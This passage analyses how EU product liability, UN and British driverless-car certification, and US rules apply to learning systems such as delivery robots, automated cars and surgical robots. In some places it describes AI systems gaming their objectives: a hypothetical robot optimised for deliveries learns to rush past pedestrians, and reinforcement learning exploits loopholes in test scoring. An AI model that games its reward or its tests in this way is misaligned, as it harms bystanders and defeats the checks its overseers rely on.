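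## Europe's product liability directive: judging the product instead of the conduct

In the European Union, the maker of a defective product must pay people the product injures, even if the maker took every reasonable precaution. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and extends this rule to software. It covers products that companies first supply or use in the EU after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December). The old directive still governs earlier products.

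Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a delivery robot to make as many deliveries per hour as it can without touching anyone. The robot learns that when a pedestrian blocks the pavement, it is quicker to speed up and pass through the gap beside them than to wait. One pedestrian steps back in surprise, falls over the robot and breaks a hip.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

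A robot's software is itself a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. A company that builds robots only for its own use is also a manufacturer, so it can't avoid liability by arguing that it never sold one. An injured pedestrian can claim compensation without having bought anything.

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. According to the preamble, the expectations that count are those of the public at large, not the victim's, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and any recall.

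Industry custom is not on the directive's list of circumstances, but it can still affect what people expect. If nearly all delivery robots wait for pedestrians, people will reasonably rely on them to wait. If none do, the argument that nobody can expect a robot to wait is weaker, because the test is what people are *entitled* to expect. But few people have settled expectations about delivery robots, so a judge would have to decide what people should expect, much as American jurors must create a norm when they apply "reasonable care".

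### Robots that keep learning

Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the delivery robot learned its manoeuvre before release and has not changed since, the manoeuvre is part of its design.

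If the robot learned the manoeuvre later, the maker might argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Makers of ordinary products can use that defence, but the robot's maker cannot use it when the defect is in software under the maker's control or is a lack of updates needed for safety. The maker has control for as long as it can supply updates, but it is not responsible if the owner fails to install one.

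A robot can legally become a new product through learning. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, this happens when its performance changes in a way that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and the change creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A robot sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new directive after a major update in 2027, though no court has yet decided such a case. If a supermarket bought the robot and retrained it enough to meet this threshold without the maker's consent, the supermarket would be liable as a manufacturer.

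### Which countries have adopted it

All 27 member states must have national laws implementing the directive in force by 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

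Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, as Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Sweden will probably miss the directive's deadline by a few weeks, because the law scheduled for a parliamentary vote on 25 November would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

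These delays matter to injured people because a directive binds governments, not companies. In a country that misses the deadline, the pedestrian could not sue the maker under the directive. Judges there must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as possible, but this may still give the pedestrian less protection than the directive requires.

### When nobody could have known

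Under the development risk defence, a maker can escape liability for a defective product by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The maker of the delivery robot therefore seems able to argue from custom, by saying that it tested for hazards as thoroughly as all its competitors and found nothing.

The leading case on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's statute implementing the 1985 directive made the defence depend on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission argued that a producer could meet this test by taking its industry's standard precautions, which would turn strict liability into negligence.

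The court held that the defence depends on the state of knowledge in general, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", and not on the practices and safety standards of the maker's industry. Whether the maker was aware of that knowledge is irrelevant. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on the market, and the court left national judges to settle what "accessible" means. The Commission still lost the case because it had not cited any British judgment that interpreted the statute in the way it feared, so the wording survived.

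Suppose the maker had tested its robot only among simulated pedestrians who followed recorded paths and never stepped back, and that every competitor did the same. In an American negligence case, that custom would be evidence of reasonable care. It would not support the European defence if accessible research had already shown how to find the problem. In 2024, for example, Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested testing driving policies on people in virtual reality. A court might well conclude that a few trials with volunteers would have exposed the defect.

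The European rule is stricter than *The T.J. Hooper*, where one towing line had already bought radios, because it does not require any firm to have acted on the knowledge. The defence also covers only ignorance of the defect, so a maker that knew its robots startled people but had found no way to prevent this could not use the defence.

Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how generally a court describes the defect. The defence will always fail if the defect is that optimised robots sometimes behave dangerously, because everyone in the field knows that. The maker has a better chance if the defect is that this particular robot tends to speed up beside a person who may step back. The narrower description fits the directive's wording better, since the maker must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect in the product, not that nobody suspected a general risk. But makers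 can still learn from general warnings in the literature where to look for defects.

The new directive may also take into account knowledge that emerges after a product's release. Under the 1985 rule, only knowledge at the time of release mattered. The new text refers to that time "or" the period during which the maker controls the product. One passage of the preamble mentions both, while another mentions only the period of control. If courts count the later period, a maker that can still update its robots will have to keep up with research published after their release.

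The defence also varies between countries. Member states may keep existing exclusions, but new ones must be limited to specific categories of products. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, so a robot maker could raise it in Germany but not in Finland.

### Makers that lag and makers that lead

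Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one is already on the market or is released later. Likewise, a new software version does not by itself make the old one defective. The reasons given in the preamble are consumer choice and the need to encourage innovation.

The rule gives some protection to makers that lag behind. If a rival launches a robot that injures half as many people, the older robot does not become defective for that reason alone. But the word "sole" leaves a court free to use the rival's robot as evidence that the danger was discoverable. Once most robots wait for pedestrians, the rival's robot may also help show that the public is entitled to expect robots to wait.

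Under the directive, an improvement to a maker's software does not by itself prove that the old version was defective. This reduces the problem Ramakrishnan describes, in which liability discourages developers from looking for faults. A recall is riskier for the maker because courts must take it into account, though it creates no presumption of a defect. The directive also contains nothing like the presumption against departing from custom that Parchomovsky and Stein criticise, so innovators and imitators face the same test.

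However, a firm cannot defend itself by showing that it leads the industry in safety, because a robot can be safer than every competitor and still lack the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the leading firm publishes research on a hazard, its findings become part of the accessible knowledge that courts will use to judge the whole industry, including that firm.

### The American search for an alternative design

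In most American states, the pedestrian would usually have to show that the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design and that the robot was not reasonably safe without it. The American Law Institute adopted this test in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. The pedestrian does not need to build a prototype, since an expert can testify that the design was practical at the time of sale. But an alternative that would have prevented this accident does not meet the test if it would have created equal or greater dangers elsewhere.

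Some courts are more generous to claimants. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California also has a consumer expectations test similar to the European one, but its courts use it only for accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience.

The pedestrian could propose several alternatives. In these invented figures, the earlier software version always waited for pedestrians but was worse at crossing roads:

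| Injuries per million deliveries | From squeezing past | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot as sold | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The earlier software version | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The robot as sold, plus a rule to wait | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A rival's robot with better sensors | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A human courier on a bicycle | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A human courier is a poor candidate because the injury rate is higher and because the test requires another design for the product, whereas a courier would replace it. Arguing that the company should have used couriers means arguing that nobody should sell delivery robots, and American courts generally reject claims against a whole category of product. The same reasoning applies to a human driver as the alternative to a driverless taxi. It is weaker for a car that people can also drive themselves, because the maker could have sold that car without the automated feature.

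A claimant can still base an alternative design on human behaviour. Couriers on foot usually wait or ask people to move, and the maker could have programmed the robot to wait or given it a stronger penalty for departing from human practice. The claimant would then have to show that the robot could safely follow the human habit.

The rival's robot proves that a safer design is possible, but not that it is reasonable. Suppose an average injury costs $100,000 and the rival's design would prevent two injuries per million deliveries. That benefit is worth 20 cents per delivery. If the design's sensors add $5,000 to the price of a robot that makes 20,000 deliveries, they cost 25 cents per delivery, so the maker could reasonably leave them out. The claimant may also struggle to learn how the rival's software works.

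The earlier software version avoids both difficulties, because the maker already owned it and it ran on the same hardware. It would have saved this pedestrian, but it would have caused one more injury per million deliveries than the robot as sold. The claimant should therefore use the earlier version only to prove that the maker knew how to make a robot wait, and propose adding only that behaviour to the new software. Waiting would prevent one injury per million deliveries, a benefit worth 10 cents per delivery. If it costs 3 cents in lost time, this is the claimant's best alternative.

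A later version is less useful, because the alternative must have been practical when the maker sold the robot. American federal courts also generally exclude evidence of improvements made after an injury when the claimant offers it to prove a defect. The claimant may use it to show that a safer design was feasible, but only if the maker disputes that.

### The same claim in Europe

Under the directive, the pedestrian would not need to propose any of these designs and could simply argue that the public is entitled to expect a robot not to rush at people on a pavement. The maker would probably reply that its robots injure fewer people than couriers do. A court may consider this as one of the circumstances, but the directive's test does not include accident-rate standards, and a low number of injuries does not show that this manoeuvre was acceptable.

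American and European results would differ most if no better design existed. If a rule to wait would have raised total injuries from five to seven, the American claim would probably fail. The European claim might still succeed, though a judge might decide that the public was not entitled to expect the removal of a manoeuvre that prevented more injuries than it caused. The directive does not mention cost, and national courts may disagree about how much weight to give it.

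The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If the pedestrian's claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs and simulation results, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. Reed Smith notes that this is a significant change in countries such as Belgium, where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

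A court must also presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory product safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. The maker would argue that its robot did exactly what training had rewarded, so nothing malfunctioned.

The pedestrian would then probably rely on another presumption, which applies if a claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving a complex case but can show that a defect is likely. The preamble names machine learning as a source of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would have to explain why its robot behaved as it did.

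### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves to national law

Some victims still have to prove fault under national law because the directive doesn't cover their claims. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for discrimination or purely financial loss. It also applies mainly to makers and suppliers. If a supermarket bought the robot and sent it through a crowded street market, the pedestrian might have a good claim against the supermarket, but would have to show carelessness.

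The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates companies and does not provide compensation for the people they injure.

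The debate has returned partly because AI agents caused harm during testing, as Jahangir explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). The product liability directive may not cover such cases, because a maker is not liable if it proves that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service. Someone injured by a prototype robot in a street trial might therefore have to rely on fault law, unless the court treated the trial as commercial use.

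Custom matters again in these claims, and its weight depends on national law. The German civil code defines negligence as failing to take the required care, which German courts distinguish from the usual care. A supermarket in Munich could cite how other supermarkets use their robots, but the pedestrian could reply, as Holmes did about the railroad, that they should all have been more careful.

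## The competent and careful human driver: certification under UN and British rules

Regulators who certify driverless cars must judge them before anyone is hurt, and on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum gave regulators a human standard to judge by. Its new rules apply to automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits. An ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Like the reasonable person of negligence law, this driver is more careful than the average one. The rules do not specify how to determine what such a driver would have done.

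### One set of requirements, two legal forms

The forum, known as WP.29, works under two treaties and approved a version of the rules for each. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the European Union and Japan, approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTRs as non-binding templates that each country can choose to turn into domestic law.

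Regulation 185 is legally still a draft. The UN Secretary-General notified the member countries of it on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month objection period (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth of the countries object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. It will not then apply in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it from that date. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, which was too early for Regulation 185.

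GTR 26 follows a different procedure. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a favourable vote at WP.29 establishes a GTR. Each country is then expected to start incorporating some or all of it, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. China told a WP.29 working party in January that its own regulation would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

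The rules cover systems that do all the driving, including those that may ask a person to take over. They therefore don't cover Tesla's supervised FSD, which relies on a driver to watch the road. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), an entry in an online library of vehicle rules.

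### What the maker has to prove

To win approval, a maker must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the example of the truck at the T-junction, the maker might claim that its car poses no unreasonable risk when another vehicle suddenly blocks the road. It would argue that the car notices the truck in time and chooses a response that works, supporting each step with simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, stresses that no single kind of test is sufficient. The maker must also show that its simulator is credible, which could be difficult if the simulated traffic consists of copies of the maker's own driving policy.

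Auditors also examine the company, which must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. These duties extend to suppliers and software developers. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on this system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). This lets a maker propose a method of driving that regulators had not thought of, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the people who review the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them.

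After release, the maker must report critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data, and its driving system must allow remote shutdown.

Regulators also want warnings that come before a crash. The European Commission has tested simple indicators on recordings of American drivers that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When measured by distance to the vehicle ahead, a random crash ranked as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such an indicator would help detect tailgating, but it would not have revealed that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses.

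Finally, the rules assume that a car's software does not learn while in use in ways that change how the car drives. A maker may still collect data from its fleet, train a new version and install it as an update. The restriction means that the system on the road is the one the authority assessed, and that a court can later test the same version. It also rules out a case that the EU's product liability directive covers, in which a robot learns a dangerous manoeuvre after its sale.

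When a driving system is updated, regulators would have to decide how much it may change before the maker needs fresh approval. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how companies manage data, training and changes to their AI, partly to avoid having to approve every update. Japan asked for a separate review of systems in which a single neural network does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing an action, because investigators may be unable to reproduce or explain such a system's mistakes. A second drafting group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. It will also consider remote assistants who advise cars, like the one who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer in Austin.

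### A model driver who only brakes

WP.29 has left the meaning of "competent and careful" to a separate guidance document, which adds no new obligations and may be adopted in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the proposed wording. Manufacturers may compare the ADS with a reference driver model, assess its behaviour, or do both, and no approach is presumed better. They must explain their choice and take account of national differences.

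A reference driver model is a mathematical model of how a good driver would respond in a traffic conflict. The best-known one appears in guidance attached to UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It covers situations such as cut-ins, where a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. The model driver notices the cut-in once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane, and considers it dangerous if a collision is less than two seconds away. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

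Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver starts braking, by 2.9 metres while the braking force builds up, and by 0.7 metres under full braking. The driver therefore avoids a crash if the gap was at least 10 metres when the cut-in became noticeable. If the gap was only 8 metres, the cars would collide with a speed difference of about 18 km/h, and the crash would count as unpreventable under the guidance.

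The result depends heavily on the reaction time. According to one response to a British government call for evidence, courts consider 1.6 seconds reasonable for human drivers. The table compares a driver who takes that long with the model and with an imaginary machine that starts braking after half a second. All three brake equally hard.

| Driver | Time before braking starts | Smallest gap that avoids a crash |
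|---|---|---|
| Human driver, by the figure attributed to courts | 1.6 s | 12.5 m |
| Model driver in Regulation 157 | 1.15 s | 10.0 m |
| Imaginary machine | 0.5 s | 6.4 m |

The model therefore sets a higher standard than the courts' figure, but a much lower one than the machine is able to meet. If a software fault made the machine hit the other car from a gap of 8 metres, it would have done no worse than the model driver, although it should have stopped in time. The guidance to Regulation 157 recognises that automated systems may be able to prevent some crashes that it classes as unpreventable.

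The model driver also never steers around an obstacle. This is a reasonable simplification for a car that must stay in its lane on a motorway. But at the T-junction, it would make straight-line braking the benchmark. If a passenger was hurt when the car only braked, that benchmark could not be used to judge whether steering was a reasonable precaution.

Waymo has developed a more demanding model. Its driver, called NIEON, is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The driver's reaction time varies, because people respond faster to some conflicts than to others. In 2022 Waymo's researchers tested NIEON and Waymo's own system in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, putting each in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's system prevented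 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

The sample was small, so the difference between 62.5% and 75% is weak evidence that the system is better. The study is more useful as a measure of the careful human driver. Even a driver who never looked away would have failed to prevent more than a third of these crashes, so a standard of "at least as safe as a careful human" still allows many deaths. The study also covers only responses to other people's mistakes, so a car could do very well on it and still create dangers of its own.

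Because makers may choose their own approach, they have an incentive to pick a lenient model. If one authority accepts it, the other members of the 1958 agreement will generally have to recognise the approval. The guidance provides some protection, since makers must justify their choice and select and process data on human drivers appropriately. But a model with a slow reaction time could also describe real drivers accurately, so the authority would have to ask whether those drivers were careful.

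### Driving as well as a future examiner

Under the behavioural approach, assessors judge whether a car drives as a good driver does in general, including when nothing goes wrong. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has been considering such an assessment for automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. Assessors would compare the car with this driver in several categories drawn from standards for human driving. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the Dutch plan and a similar British one. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework examiners use to assess learners, initially to judge applications to run commercial pilots.

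An examiner could fail a car for rolling through a stop sign or passing a stopped school bus even if nobody was nearby. A model of emergency braking would not detect either violation. The examiner-level driver is also a much higher benchmark than the average motorist, and is easy to explain to the public. But an ordinary drive may include no emergencies, so an examiner learns little from it about how the car would handle one. A human who passes a driving test has usually shown the general judgement needed for unfamiliar situations, whereas a neural network may drive perfectly for an hour and then misread a construction zone. Assessors therefore also need to simulate rare events, and for that they need some idea of how a good driver would respond.

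Both approaches define careful driving incompletely, but they have different weaknesses. A maker that used both an attentive driver model for emergencies and an examiner's assessment for ordinary driving would therefore find it harder to hide a fault.

### Britain's three candidates

A driverless car in Britain will need technical approval and then authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Gardner expects the UN rules to play a central role in technical approval. To authorise a vehicle, the Secretary of State for Transport must be satisfied that it can drive itself "safely and legally", and must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, these principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall.

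Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered three safety standards. A vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver.

The choice of standard affects whether Waymo's school bus incidents count against it. Its fleet would easily meet the third standard, because its overall injury record is far better than the average driver's. The incidents would not count under the second either, because they caused no accident. They clearly count only under the first, since a competent and careful driver waits for the bus. The second is stricter than the first in another respect, because even careful drivers occasionally cause accidents.

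Everyone who answered the Law Commissions' consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended leaving the decision to the Secretary of State. When the government later proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

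The disagreement continued in 2025, when the government asked for evidence on the principles. In its summary of the 80 responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport reports that 27% of those who answered agreed with all of its considerations about careful and competent automated driving, and another 46% agreed with most of them. Many of the second group thought it difficult, or even wrong, to compare people and machines directly. Others said that public expectations are closer to those for trains and aircraft than to those for ordinary motorists. The responses are a poor guide to public opinion, because 65 came from organisations, including nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers but no disability groups.

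Researchers for the department also held six workshops with members of the public. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They found the phrase ambiguous and tended to describe good driving by behaviour rather than accident rates. Some suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, which is close to the Dutch idea.

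### Why the draft has no higher standard and no number

The draft principles of June 2026 require automated vehicles to match careful and competent human drivers, although the Act would allow a higher standard. The department rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one, and the behaviours respondents associated with it, such as detecting hazards earlier, were mostly ones they also expected of a careful driver. It also said that a higher standard would add to the UN requirements and probably delay the vehicles and any reduction in deaths they would bring.

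How much delay counts against a higher standard depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that driverless cars meeting the lower standard would prevent 300 of the injuries that human drivers cause each year, starting now, and that cars meeting a higher standard would prevent 500 a year but arrive two years later. After five years, the higher standard would have prevented more injuries in total. If the delay were only six months, that would take 15 months. The lower standard is easier to defend if the government plans to raise it later, since software updates could improve cars already on the road.

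Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that authorisation comes before large-scale use, when there is too little data to test such a target. The department is clearly right about deaths. American drivers cause one death per 74 million miles, and a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A pilot of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 44 years to drive that far.

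Injury crashes are common enough for a numerical target to be useful much sooner. At the rate in Waymo's comparison, average drivers would have seven or eight in two million miles, while a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have one or two. The same pilot would cover that distance in five months, and such a fleet would have about an 85% chance of showing by then that it was better than average. British crash rates differ, and the department notes that some police forces have had problems recording collisions. But the calculation suggests that the government could adopt a numerical target for injuries during a pilot, even if it could not use one before allowing the first car on the road.

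A more basic problem is that such a target would compare the fleet with average drivers instead of careful ones, whose crash rate nobody knows. The department instead expects that if each vehicle behaves as a careful driver would, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That does not follow if assessors miss a situation the software handles badly, because every car in the fleet will then make the same mistake. The Act requires a yearly review of the whole fleet, which could reveal such a fault, but only after the cars were in use.

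### Predictable driving and law-abiding data

Two of the ten draft principles deal with how closely a machine must behave like people. Principle 5 says that self-driving vehicles should behave predictably, in ways that other road users understand. This is a reason to follow custom even when a different manoeuvre would be slightly better for the car, because pedestrians and drivers expect vehicles to do what they usually do. The self-play experiments gave this some support, since cars anchored to human driving usually caused fewer collisions in human traffic.

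Principle 10 limits which customs a maker can cite. When a maker compares its vehicle with human drivers or uses data from them, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A maker therefore could not use recordings of thousands of drivers rolling through junctions to show that rolling is safe. It also could not simply reuse recordings of expert drivers in San Francisco, where people drive on the other side of the road.

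The two principles can conflict. If most drivers on a road exceed the limit by 5 mph, others may find a car most predictable if it does the same. Principle 1 settles this conflict because it calls for vehicles to obey speed limits and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road. It is less helpful where the law sets no rule, such as on how long to wait before edging into a busy junction. The maker would then need data on drivers who are both law-abiding and representative, and careful drivers may differ in how long they wait.

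These principles are a draft, and the final text may differ.

### A minimum that could become a maximum

Both sets of rules treat the competent and careful human driver as a minimum. The UN standard requires a system to perform "at least" at that level and, separately, to pose no unreasonable risk. If a machine does not avoid a crash when it could easily have done so, an authority might treat that failure as an unreasonable risk, even if no human could have avoided the crash. Competition and fear of lawsuits also give makers reasons to exceed the minimum. A European court could find a car defective even if it met the minimum, and an American jury has similar freedom under *The T.J. Hooper*.

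Critics fear that the minimum will in practice become the goal. Several respondents to the British call for evidence argued that comparison with human drivers, especially average ones, risks entrenching an unambitious standard. For example, the maker of the imaginary machine that brakes after half a second could spend money on avoiding crashes from gaps between 6.4 and 10 metres, but would get no credit in a test based on the model driver. If the extra work also made the car brake harder or more often, a behavioural assessor who values smooth driving might mark the car down.

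A benchmark based on people also changes more slowly than the technology. In ten years, Regulation 157's driver will still take 1.15 seconds to start braking unless regulators rewrite the guidance. They could keep the benchmark from becoming a ceiling on safety by also comparing each new system with the best ones already approved, though that would raise the same difficulties as Diamantis's moving average. It would be simpler to ask makers to explain in the safety case every crash that their own sensors and brakes could have prevented, whether or not a person could have.

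The worry that a human standard will limit machine performance is most convincing for ordinary emergencies, where machines react faster than people and the model driver is a lenient benchmark. It is less convincing for tasks that people do well, such as recognising a school bus or obeying a police officer's hand signal, because some machines still fall short of the human standard there.

### How an unfamiliar manoeuvre would fare

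Neither set of rules forbids a manoeuvre just because people do not attempt it. The Department for Transport accepts that automated driving may sometimes "look and feel different to a human". Under the UN rules, the maker of the car that drifts around the truck could include simulations and track tests in its safety case, and the authority would have to judge them. But the draft GTR also stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and must comply with traffic rules. If the car hit a cyclist while drifting, the maker would have trouble arguing that the truck was the only cause.

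Several of the British principles would apply to the drift, and they point in different directions:

| Draft principle | Effect on the case for drifting |
|---|---|
| 1. Obey traffic law and the Highway Code | Against, if the car crosses a line it may not cross |
| 2. Keep control and drive stably, even in unexpected events | Probably against, because the tyres slide |
| 3. Respond to hazards in time to avoid or reduce harm | For, if braking would fail |
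| 5. Behave predictably | Against, though the truck has already surprised everyone |
| 6. Avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group | Depends on the danger to cyclists |

Principle 6 might be decisive. In the truck example, a car trained with *β* = 1 caused fewer injuries in total but hit 12 times as many cyclists as human drivers. An assessor who looked only at these encounters would probably reject it. The maker could reply that the principle concerns risk on the road as a whole, and that its car protects cyclists so much better in ordinary traffic that they are safer overall. The draft does not specify which comparison applies.

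Evasive steering without a drift has much better prospects. It keeps the car stable, some human drivers do it, and other road users can understand it. A maker could strengthen its case by limiting the manoeuvre to when braking would fail and the sensors show empty space beside the truck. The Secretary of State must have regard to the principles but does not have to treat each one as a pass/fail test, so strong evidence on principle 3 could outweigh some loss of predictability.

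Reviewers' caution may be a greater obstacle to unusual manoeuvres than the text of the rules. An official who authorises a strange manoeuvre will be blamed if it kills someone, whereas few people will notice the deaths that result from refusing it. Certification could therefore add to the burden on innovators that Parchomovsky and Stein describe. It could also reduce that burden, because a maker could show a jury unfamiliar with the manoeuvre that an independent authority had accepted its safety case.

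### American plans for tests

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, and its law makes it hard to adopt the UN's standard of a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires federal standards to be objective enough for them to tell whether a vehicle complies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and driverless car developers, supported approval of the UN global technical regulation but told NHTSA that the competent and careful driver standard lacks "objective measurement criteria". It prefers measurable tests in specific traffic scenarios.

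The Alliance also objected to the absolute ban on causing collisions, because sensors can be blocked and cars need distance to stop. It thought a duty to obey traffic rules would be unworkable as a federal standard, because state and local laws vary and often call for judgement. The first objection has some force, although a ban on *causing* collisions does not cover every collision involving a car. The second is a weaker argument about what cars should do, because human drivers have to obey the same varying laws. Regulation 157 partly resolves the complaint about measurement, since anyone can calculate whether its model driver would have stopped. But this works only because the model covers a few motorway situations, and nobody has a comparable formula for the whole driving task.

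NHTSA has begun work on tests of its own. *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the agency's plans for July 2026, which include a future rule on "behavioral competencies", the things an automated vehicle must be able to do. The tests would have to be objective, practicable and repeatable, and NHTSA would choose measures to track the safety results of each competency. The agency has not yet proposed the rule, and Sidley doubts that it will finish the work under the present administration. Most of the other planned rules only adapt existing standards to cars without drivers, for example by reconsidering whether such cars need sun visors.

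Safety cases have a weaker role in the American plans than in the UN rules. The Alliance argues that mandatory safety cases and audits would regulate a company's internal processes, whereas federal vehicle standards traditionally regulate the vehicle's performance. NHTSA has withdrawn a 2025 proposal for AV STEP, a separate programme to evaluate automated vehicles. It is instead preparing voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, behavioural competencies and remote assistance, and will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027.

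Objective tests would give makers more certainty than an approval authority's opinion, and would make it harder for a company to pass by writing a persuasive argument. But developers can train for a published test, and reinforcement learning can exploit loopholes in the scoring, as it did in the Estonian simulations. NHTSA could reduce this problem by varying the details of each test and keeping some scenarios secret, though makers that certify their own vehicles would then find it harder to know whether they comply. For an unfamiliar manoeuvre, much would depend on how the tests define success. Evasive steering could pass a test that requires the car to avoid the truck without hitting anyone else, but it would fail one that requires the car to stop in its lane, which would make the human habit of braking compulsory.

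## Surgical robots: approval by comparison with existing devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges most medical devices that need review against an older product, not against a person. It usually lets a company sell a new device of moderate risk once it accepts that the device is equivalent to one already on the market. This approach suits most current surgical robots, which move only as a surgeon's hands direct, but it is a poor fit for robots that learn to perform surgery by themselves. Researchers have begun to test such robots on living animals.

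### A robot that learned to clip and cut

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University trained a robot to perform one part of a gallbladder removal. The robot puts three clips on the duct that drains the gallbladder and three on the artery that supplies it, then cuts each between the clips. This takes 17 steps, including the grasping and return movements. The robot completed all of them on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, with nobody correcting it.

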